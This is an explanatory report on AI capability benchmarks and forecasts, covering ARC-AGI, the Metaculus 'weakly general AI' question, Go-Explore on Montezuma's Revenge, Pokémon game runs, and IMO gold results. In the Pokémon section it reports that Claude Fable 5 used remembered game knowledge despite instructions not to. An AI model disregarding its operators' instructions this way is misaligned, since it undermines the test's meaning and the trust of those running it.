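Its designers treat any score below 5% as noise, so all three systems fell from respectable scores to effectively zero. This suggests that success on ARC-AGI-1 reflected a narrower ability than most people assumed. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a test designed to defeat existing systems will naturally give them low scores. The better evidence is that people could still solve the new puzzles without training.

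*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a harness that adds a search and a step that judges the reasoning behind each candidate answer. In February 2026, the system scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set at $38.99 per task. The best commercial model without such a harness, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task. The harness thus added almost 19 points for about two and a half times the price.

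These systems all needed commercial models, so none could win the prize. In December 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private set under the contest's limits. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24.03%. Chen was the first to win an ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

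*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents, each with its own workspace, write and test candidate programs for transforming the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The underlying open model has 176 billion parameters, far too many for the permitted hardware, so the system drops some components and stores others at three-bit precision. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices rather than to a single idea. The hardware limit kept large models out only until somebody worked out how to run one efficiently.

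### ARC-AGI-3 and the limit on actions

The organizers abandoned fixed puzzles in the third version of ARC, which appeared in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that even a carefully built set of puzzles becomes open to overfitting once developers expand their training data to target it. The new version puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has to learn what its actions do by trying them, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019, when he listed the lack of interaction among ARC's weaknesses.

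Games offer a new opening for brute force, because a program can try every action and map the results. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early preview of ARC-AGI-3 in which the score was the number of levels completed, and the number of actions only broke ties. The time limit allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, enough for plenty of trial and error.

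The full version includes the number of actions in the score. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the median number of actions among those who finished a level became the human baseline for it. A system that takes many more actions than that gets little credit, even if it wins. This restricts brute force more reliably than a cost limit does, because computing power gets cheaper every year and a fixed budget buys more search, while the action baseline stays the same. A system can still compute for any length of time between moves, and can even run a brute-force search inside its own simulation of the game. But to build that simulation, it must first work out the rules from a few observations, which is the ability Chollet wanted to test.

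In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported first scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in one of two official settings. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The organizers had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could win, and acknowledged they had been wrong about the leading models.

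### The same model with a better memory

The other official setting gave GPT-6 Astra only 62.7%, so more than a third of its best score depended on the harness. OpenAI had drawn attention to this problem in July, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed much of this on the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves from view when the record grew too long. OpenAI changed two general settings to keep the reasoning and summarize old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

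In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out any harness that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the developer reports them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both its standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and a "provider adapter", which uses the company's own memory features.

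| Model, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from Faisal, who also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize defends that harness as the fairest way to compare companies and believes that a future general AI should be able to cope with it.

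This harness gain doesn't look like a shortcut. The settings supply no knowledge of the games, and a person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly. The adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run against $26,000 for the 62.7% run, whereas brute force normally costs more. The low scores under the standard setup look more like Messick's construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when a poor reader fails a history test. Land's gain on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to classify, because it came from an extra search designed with these puzzles in mind.

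The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with a score of 72.56%, under the same ban on internet access that applies to ARC-AGI-2.

### Did engineering produce the ability or wear down the test?

Chollet himself expected in 2019 that a successful solver would generate candidate programs, test them against the examples and choose the best. Icecuber, Greenblatt and Frieder all built solvers of this kind. If people also solve puzzles by forming guesses and checking them, then a model combined with a search may have the ability being tested, and its use of search is not a valid objection. ARC Prize (2025) went further and wrote that "refinement is intelligence", where refinement means repeatedly improving a candidate answer with feedback.

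The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) takes the opposite view in its title. Each version of the benchmark looked out of reach, attracted prize money and engineers, and was beaten within a few years or months. Some of the improvement came from familiarity with the test. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that a Google model used ARC's color code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC material. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a high score may show an aptitude for this class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

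The two views disagree mainly about who did the learning. Icecuber's program could use only operations its programmer had thought of in advance, so the programmer had done nearly all of it. GPT-4o wrote its own programs, but Greenblatt devised the procedure and the prompts. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game's objects and rules and, when given a code interpreter, wrote its own simulators and planners for games it had never seen. The engineers' share of the work on each puzzle shrank with each system. The optimization story fits the early results on ARC-AGI-1 well, but the results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that the leading models can learn the rules of a small unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people do.

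The 2026 contest winners fall somewhere in between. They passed a test of hidden puzzles offline and with little computing power, which rules out most of the older shortcuts, but they also had more than a year to prepare for a format they knew. Testing whether a system that has solved a puzzle can use the same rule elsewhere is one way to find out how much they learned. *PotARCin* (2026) proposes this test for ARC-AGI-1, where scores are now close to the maximum.

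ARC Prize does not regard even the 99.9% score as proof of general intelligence, since the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals. It is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Low scores on ARC-AGI-4 would not show that today's models used brute force on ARC-AGI-3, because inventing something is a different ability from learning the rules of a game. New games made by people who had no part in the first set would be a better test of that.

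## A forecasting question on "weakly general AI"

The organizers of the ARC Prize can write new puzzles when a system beats the old ones. A forecasting question is harder to revise because people have already answered it as worded. Anthony (2020) put one such question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, to Metaculus forecasters on January 18, 2020. People have since quoted the median answer as a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

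According to its background text, Metaculus (2023) asked the question because experts disagreed widely about when general AI would arrive. In one survey, half of AI researchers expected at least even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. Metaculus wanted to narrow that range, which required everyone to forecast the same event.

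The event is the public announcement of a single unified software system that can do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

- **Turing test:** reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- **Winograd schemas:** score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the WinoGrande dataset, or on a comparable set where people also score 90% or more.
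- **SAT mathematics:** reach the 75th percentile of that year's students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages. The training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though other mathematics problems are allowed if they are arguably distinct.
- **Montezuma's Revenge:** learn this Atari game from the picture on the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

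"Unified" means the system is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on a test question or report its progress while it plays a game. Without this clause, a developer could bundle a separate chatbot, exam solver and game-playing program and claim to have met the criteria.

### Conversation, common sense and school mathematics

With the Loebner Prize gone, an adjudicator has to decide what kind of test a chatbot would have had to pass to win the silver medal. Metaculus's moderators noted that judges in past contests had given the chatbots Winograd schemas, and concluded that the test must be adversarial, with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates this criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. GPT-4.5's success with students and paid online workers as judges therefore doesn't settle whether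 the criterion has been met.

Metaculus has also had trouble with related questions. In March 2025 it resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as "Ambiguous". Another question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed to forecasts by December 2024 but had not yet been resolved.

The second criterion is about common sense. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the reader has to know that a container must be larger than what goes into it.

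Language models can answer these questions without modification. A tester replaces the pronoun with each candidate and compares the probabilities the model assigns to each version. If "because the trophy is too big" is more probable than "because the suitcase is too big", the model's answer is "trophy".

A model can sometimes find the answer by word association. In "The dog buried the bone because it was full", the word "full" is associated with dogs much more than with bones, so a program can pick the dog without understanding why an animal would bury food. WinoGrande used an algorithm to filter out test problems that such associations gave away, and the criterion requires this sort of robustness.

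In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had met three of the four criteria. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. GPT-3 seems too early for the Winograd criterion. In OpenAI's 2020 tests, it scored close to 90% on the original schemas but below 80% on WinoGrande, where GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. Models fine-tuned on WinoGrande's training questions passed 90% by 2022, but the unified clause is meant to exclude models specialized for one dataset. Today's leading general models would very probably pass 90%.

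The SAT criterion tests school mathematics and the ability to read a page with diagrams. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in OpenAI's tests, well above the required level. The harder requirement is that the training data include no more than nine SAT exams. A developer could have met this limit without much effort in 2020, but the large part of the public web that developers now train on probably contains far more exams, and outsiders can't count them. On a strict reading, the limit may disqualify every leading language model for a reason that has little to do with mathematical ability. Thresholds usually get easier to meet as methods improve, but this one got harder because developers changed how they train models.

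### Why Montezuma's Revenge was hard

The player in Montezuma's Revenge explores an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding traps. When the question opened, the usual way to build a game-playing program was reinforcement learning, in which the program starts with more or less random actions and gradually learns to repeat those that earn rewards. This works well when rewards are frequent, but in Montezuma's Revenge a player may need hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next.

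Suppose that reaching the first key takes ten correct moves in a row and that a program moving at random has a one-in-four chance of getting each one right. It will reach the key about once in a million attempts, or about once in a trillion if the key is twenty moves away. Until it first succeeds, the program has nothing to learn from.

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually failed to get out of the first room. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reports that classic algorithms scored 2,500 points or less and never finished level 1, even with up to 22 billion frames of experience. At 60 frames a second, 22 billion frames is about 100,000 hours of play, a thousand times what the Metaculus criterion allows.

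Researchers then tried "intrinsic motivation", which gives the program a bonus for reaching places it has rarely seen. The best such algorithm averaged 11,347 points and finished level 1 in one of ten tries. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected two causes for the remaining failures, which they called detachment and derailment. In detachment, the program might explore half of one maze, then move to a second and use up all the bonuses there. By then it has forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the first maze, and the path back no longer earns a bonus. In derailment, the program tries to return to a promising place, but its built-in random actions make it fall into a pit on the way.

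### How Go-Explore solved it

In November 2018 a team at Uber's AI laboratory announced an algorithm that avoided both faults. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, describe a search that repeats the following steps:

1. **Store.** The program shrinks each frame to a gray picture of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Frames that look the same at this resolution count as one "cell". An archive holds every cell found so far, along with the best sequence of actions that led to it.
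2. **Choose.** The program picks a cell from the archive at random, with a preference for promising ones such as recent discoveries.
3. **Return.** It loads the emulator's saved state for that cell, like a player loading a saved game. This let it finish level 1 about 45 times faster than replaying the actions from the start.
4. **Explore.** From there it presses random buttons, usually repeating the previous one. It uses no neural network.
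5. **Update.** Any new cell goes into the archive. If the program has found a better way to a known cell, it replaces the old one.

In the invented example, a program that can save its state after the tenth move needs about two million attempts instead of a trillion. It needs about a million for the first ten moves and another million for the next ten.

The search visited 37 rooms on average, some of them beyond level 1, and finished level 1 in 65% of runs. But it produced only a list of button presses, which fails if anything in the game differs slightly. The team therefore added a second phase, in which a neural network learned to play from the screen by imitating several of the solutions. Training games began with a random delay so that the network couldn't rely on exact timing. The network averaged 35,410 points, slightly above the human expert average of 34,900.

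A second version used game-specific knowledge. The programmers wrote code that read the character's position, room, level and number of keys off the screen, and defined cells by these values. After the imitation phase, its networks averaged 469,209 points. Some scored more than two million, well above the human record of about 1.2 million.

### The objection about deterministic play

Many readers objected to the word "solved". In an Atari emulator, the same button presses always produce the same game, and Go-Explore's search depended on this determinism. An agent could in principle finish a level by replaying a memorized sequence without looking at the screen. Since about 2015, researchers had guarded against memorization by starting each game with a random delay of up to 30 steps. A 2017 proposal went further with "sticky actions", which randomly repeat some of the player's actions throughout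 the game.

The team had tested only with the delay. In early December it tested its existing networks on games with sticky actions, which they had not been trained on, and the two versions averaged 19,540 and 72,543 points. Both averages were far below the original scores but still above the previous record. The team then repeated the imitation phase with sticky actions included. The table also gives the scores from *First return then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020), which appeared in *Nature* in 2021.

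| Go-Explore's average score | No game-specific knowledge | With game-specific knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018, random delay | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| December 2018, sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| *Nature* version, sticky actions | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

The rerun rules out the possibility that the final networks had merely memorized button presses. It does not address the objection that the search itself needed a deterministic game with saved states. Lehman and colleagues replied that this is often acceptable. Engineers building a rescue robot, for example, care whether the finished robot can cope with wind and rubble, and they can train it in a simulator that they freeze and rewind. They could not do this with a system that must learn directly in the real world. The researchers asked which of these two problems Montezuma's Revenge was supposed to represent, suspected that few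 people had considered the question, and proposed separate benchmarks for each.

The *Nature* version also includes a variant that returns to a stored cell by playing the game until it gets there. This variant needs no saved states and can handle randomness throughout training, but Ecoffet and colleagues found this way of returning less efficient.

The Metaculus question opened fourteen months after Go-Explore's announcement, and its wording excludes the original method. Loading a saved state is not one of the standard controls. The 100-hour limit allows about 21.6 million frames, far fewer than Go-Explore used in training. A network that only plays one game also can't pass the mathematics exam the question requires. Go-Explore would have met the letter of a criterion that simply said "finish Montezuma's Revenge", by pressing random buttons and returning to saved states.

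### Language models at the controls

Language models already know what a key, a ladder and a skull are, so they can plan before they earn any points in the game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tests this with Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using a computer through its screen. Operator couldn't see the original game well enough to play it, so the author built a simplified platform game of roughly similar complexity. The agent recognized the hazards and worked out how to use a vaguely described grappling tool. It then got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was moving upward, and finished only after the author explained this. The author concluded that Operator met the original intent of the Montezuma criterion. That seems generous, since the game was easier and Operator had written instructions and the author's help.

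In September 2026 OpenAI's Astra played the real game through level 3. Later levels are nearly identical, so it had completed all of the game's distinct content. The game stayed paused while the model reasoned, and the person who ran it doubted whether the run met the question's detailed criteria.

A lenient adjudicator could ignore the pauses, because the criterion limits hours of play and doesn't mention time spent thinking. But "real-time" may mean that the system has to keep up with the game. A person must time a jump over a moving hazard, whereas a model that can think for a minute between frames faces something closer to a puzzle. The number of rooms may be a bigger obstacle. Level 1 contains 24 rooms, and a player can finish it without visiting all of them, so reaching the end of level 3 doesn't prove that Astra explored all 24. A log of the rooms it visited would show whether it did.

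### Pokémon and the help a harness gives

The Montezuma criterion restricts the system's inputs, but the public challenge to finish a Pokémon game, which began with a livestream of Anthropic's Claude in early 2025, had no such rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before Claude Opus 4.7 finished the closely related Pokémon Red.

*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) attributes Gemini's early win to a stronger harness. A later Gemini run did without several aids, including a small map, data on which squares the character could walk on, and helper agents with ready-made instructions for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles. With a harness comparable to Claude's, Gemini finished the game only about two months before Claude did, so most of its apparent one-year lead came from the harness.

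Claude's own progress is also hard to separate from its harness. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored a key card on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached the last cave quickly but stayed there for months, largely because it failed to recognize the floor switches that it had to push boulders onto. Opus 4.7 recognized the switches, but its harness had changed too. The new harness added a zoom tool, storage for screenshots and the ability to press more buttons at a time, but it lacked some aids from before, such as a second copy of Claude that checked the first one's work. Better vision was probably decisive, since Opus 4.7 recognized the switches without zooming in, but nobody appears to have checked by running the older models on the new harness.

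Anthropic removed most of these aids for its next model. According to the company's caption to *Claude Fable 5 beats Pokémon FireRed only using vision*, the model finished the game using only screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. Anthropic published no harness code or step count, so an independent blogger built a similar setup. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) reports that Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40.

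The blogger then read Fable 5's reasoning and found that, despite instructions not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon, it had listed which town to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect 141 turns before receiving an item called Oak's Parcel. A harness with no map restricts a model less if the model was trained on walkthroughs. The same may be true of Montezuma's Revenge, which players have been mapping for about forty years. The Metaculus criterion limits old exams in the training data but not old game guides.

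A criterion that only requires a system to reach a set point in a game also doesn't measure how well the system played. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) timed three models to the first badge in Pokémon Blue. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 and Grok 4.6 took 477,140, compared with a human record of about 40,435.

A forecast can specify some of this. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training and no more help than Claude's harness gave. Its post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted this as achieved by August, citing Opus 4.7's win and Fable's completion of FireRed in about 50 hours. Limiting the help makes the result much easier to interpret, although it doesn't rule out the use of memorized guides.

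### Still open, and what forecasters are pricing

As of December 2026, there is no public report that the "weakly general AI" question has resolved. Metaculus still listed it as open in its most recent available forecast, which gave a 25% chance that the date would fall before September 23, 2026.

The case that AI has met the milestone in spirit is much stronger for 2026 than for 2020, the date some people prefer. *Pushing Operator to the Limit* supports the 2020 date by citing GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat the human benchmark on 57 Atari games. But GPT-3 fell well short on WinoGrande, and Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57 was tested under easier, mostly deterministic conditions. For 2026, Planned Obsolescence reports that AI agents have settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and it would be odd to deny such systems the label "weakly general"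 over an unexplored room in an Atari game. If the forecasting question is meant to measure broad competence at short mental tasks, AI now appears to have that competence even though the question remains open.

Other forecasters hold to the text. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, one trader in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the Montezuma and unified-system requirements. The market was to resolve by agreement among industry experts, and another user refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased. Loose terms shift the dispute from the wording to the judge, but strict terms can be gamed, as Alexander (2026) suggests in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* by complaining that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". Still, forecasters who read the wording carefully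 would have good reason to feel cheated if Metaculus now resolved the question in spirit.

Another complaint is that many forecasters answered the headline without considering the criteria. An old version of the question's web address refers to the "first artificial general intelligence system", apparently its original title. In October 2025 the page listed five "key factors" proposed by users. The two with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. None of the five mentioned the Turing test, Winograd schemas, the SAT or an Atari game.

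The forecasts give a more mixed picture. The table compares the median forecast for this question with the median for a companion question, which has harder criteria and omits the word "weakly".

| Date of forecast | Median, "weakly general AI" | Median, "general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | not available |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
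| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In Metaculus data from December 2024 to June 2026, the median date for the "weakly general AI" question stayed two years away while the models improved a great deal. Between October 2025 and June 2026 it moved eight months later, while the median for the harder question moved four months earlier. People who were only guessing when AGI would arrive should have moved both dates in the same direction, so at least some forecasters were probably thinking about the Atari game, or about how long anyone would take to test it. Both medians then moved earlier, which fits either explanation.

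Even a clean resolution would be weak evidence about jobs or research, because all four tasks are short and a system could do them without being able to replace most office workers. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges a related problem with its own forecasts, which used tasks that were disproportionately easy for AI because they were chosen partly for being easy to specify. The remaining delay on the Metaculus question depends less on new abilities than on whether somebody will arrange a Turing test with informed judges, document a full exploration of a forty-year-old game, and persuade a moderator that the training data held fewer than ten SAT exams. People who quote September 2027 as the expected arrival of AGI are therefore mostly quoting a forecast of when these steps will be finished.

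## Mathematics milestones: Olympiad gold and open problems

The mathematics in the "weakly general AI" question is school-level. Forecasters have also set a much harder target, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for pre-university students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to write full proofs for three problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, and roughly 8% of contestants win gold.

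### A bet between two forecasters

In November 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how AI would progress and wanted a concrete prediction on which they disagreed. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, as Christiano (2022) recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. They staked their reputations, and because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, a gold medal would double the odds that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster, for someone who took both numbers at face value. Christiano also said a gold might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

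Christiano had raised his estimate after looking through old problems. He still thought that hard combinatorics problems, which tend to need a new idea each time, were out of reach. He worried that a conventional theorem prover could win gold without them, because he expected a program with no AI to solve most Olympiad geometry. A former IMO silver medalist made the same point in the comments, using the 2015 contest. Two of that year's problems were geometry that a program could solve mechanically with algebra, and three more might also suit special-purpose software. Such software might therefore score 35 of 42 points without being remotely able to attempt the sixth problem.

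### Terms and disputes

The two men borrowed most of their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed AI contest. The challenge required developers to release their system as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. Yudkowsky objected that such a requirement could make a prediction count as false even though the technical capability existed, and the bet left it out.

A Manifold market based on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader complained that this biased the market toward "yes", since only one of the two had to judge the result generously.

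Early in 2025, traders argued about whether results on old problems should count. One thought a new OpenAI model should qualify if it reached gold level on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that the system had to exist before the contest. Christiano ruled on the market's page that only the 2025 Olympiad still counted. A model trained after a contest may have read the solutions, and outsiders can't easily check a company's claim that it filtered them out.

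Christiano later posted much more detailed terms. A company could grade its own proofs, as long as its conclusion looked defensible, but partial credit would not count. The system had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours. If a company didn't disclose the running time and the design seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computing, he would assume the system had exceeded the limit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the one that won, although a single system could split its computing power among a hundred approaches and pick its final answer automatically.

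### How the bet ended

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's Olympiad, scoring 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Christiano confirmed the result, and the prediction market, which had stood at 45% earlier that month, resolved "yes". Neither model solved Problem 6, so Christiano's other prediction, about the hardest problem, held up.

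Both models were unreleased. A related market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved "no" on the same contest, so Yudkowsky was right to worry about the open-source clause, which would have produced a miss.

OpenAI had three former medalists mark its proofs, while IMO coordinators marked Google's by the criteria they used for students' proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, note that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the system or the process behind them. The public therefore has only the companies' word that the models kept to the time limit and used no tools.

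The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, explained that such details matter because they can change a team's result. A team that might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold if its leader gave the students several days per problem, rewrote the questions in a more convenient form, let all six students work together, and submitted only the best answer. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance. Christiano's terms had dealt with several of these variations and deliberately allowed one, since a model that explores many approaches at once is a bit like a team working together.

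### AlphaGeometry and its baselines

By then, researchers had tested Christiano's suspicion about geometry. Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry in January 2024. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as approaching the level of an average IMO gold medalist.

AlphaGeometry combines a deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies a fixed list of geometric rules to the given facts, along with some algebra on angles, ratios and distances, until it proves the statement or runs out of new conclusions. It can't add anything to the diagram, but many Olympiad proofs need an extra point. When the engine gets stuck, the language model proposes a point and the engine runs again.

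For example, suppose the sides AB and AC of a triangle are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so their angles match. To teach the model which points to add, the team generated 100 million theorems and proofs by running the engine on random diagrams, without using any human proofs.

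AlphaGeometry was tested on 30 IMO geometry problems from 2000 onward, translated into the program's own language. It solved 25, while the best earlier program in the comparison, which used Wu's method, solved 10.

Wu's method, from the 1970s, turns geometry into algebra. For example, to prove that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, we can place the ends of the diameter at A = (−1, 0) and B = (1, 0). A third point C = (x, y) is on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0, and the lines CA and CB are perpendicular if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. The second equation expands to the first, so the theorem holds. Harder theorems involve many such equations, and the method eliminates variables one at a time until it can check whether the conclusion follows. It needs no insight into the diagram, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory.

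Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reran Wu's method with different software. It solved 15 of the 30 problems, 14 of them within five seconds on a laptop, even though four of the 30 could not be entered into the software. AlphaGeometry had failed to solve two of those 15.

In December 2025, Duan, Liang and colleagues published a more damaging comparison, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025). They replaced the language model with a program that added points at random and reran a deduction engine. It solved 25 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry. They then built HAGeo, which calculates coordinates for the diagram and gives priority to points with special properties, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. HAGeo solved 28 problems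 on ordinary processors, without a neural network.

| System | Solved, of 30 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as Trinh and colleagues ran it | 10 | no |
| AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone | 14 | no |
| Wu's method, as Sinha and colleagues ran it | 15 | no |
| Deduction engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 | no |
| Deduction engine and Wu's method | 21 | no |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | yes |
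| Duan and colleagues' engine with random points | 25 | no |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | 27 | yes |
| HAGeo | 28 | no |
| AlphaGeometry2 (2025) | 30 | yes |

The average silver medalist would have solved about 22.9 of these problems and the average gold medalist 25.9, counting partial credit. Duan and colleagues also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong, which would reduce its score to 24.

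In the 2024 comparison, the language model seemed to add 11 problems to the bare engine's score and 7 to the score with the best hand-written rules. Later baselines removed most of the support for the natural conclusion that the model had learned to spot the right extra point as a geometer would, since a program without that ability also scored 25. The result mainly showed that Olympiad geometry problems, once someone has translated them into the right language, are unusually easy to solve by fast deduction plus trial and error.

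The baselines also have weaknesses. Duan and colleagues' engine runs about twenty times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, which makes up for many bad guesses, and they worked on a problem set that had been public for almost two years. The 21 problems Sinha and colleagues solved also relied on the AlphaGeometry team's deduction engine, so that result doesn't come purely from an older method. And AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems with less than 2% of its usual search, so its language model probably does choose points much better than chance. The headline score didn't require the language model, but nobody could have known that from the baselines in the original paper.

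The problem set also favored the program because it left out about a quarter of the relevant geometry problems, which AlphaGeometry's language couldn't express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the next version solved all 30 problems in the set, but only 42 of 50 in a set covering every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. Six of the eight it failed to solve were problems it couldn't express.

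### How close the shortcut came to gold

At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind combined AlphaGeometry 2 with AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes the precautions. The team froze AlphaProof before the problems came out, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and two outside mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, judged the results.

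AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems for 28 points, one short of gold. Christiano later called this a good match for the route he had feared, and estimated that solving these kinds of problem is enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years. In one of those years, Christiano's time limit would have been the main obstacle to a win for Yudkowsky, because the system needed two to three days of computing. Rejecting it for that reason would have been harsh, since a faster computer would have fixed the problem. But the system was also specialized and depended on people to translate the questions.

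The Google and OpenAI models that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. Google had given its model extra training on theorem proving, and had provided it with a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems. OpenAI's researchers said they had done very little work specific to the Olympiad. A general model that writes proofs is much better evidence of mathematical reasoning than a geometry engine, because no one has found a random-guessing baseline that writes such proofs.

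The gold medal still overstated the models' ability. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, uses difficulty ratings by the US team coach Evan Chen. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many easy or medium problems. Because no problem was rated between 25 and 50, the contest could not show whether the new models matched AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. On Problem 1, the models wrote paragraphs of algebra where a person can see that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle.

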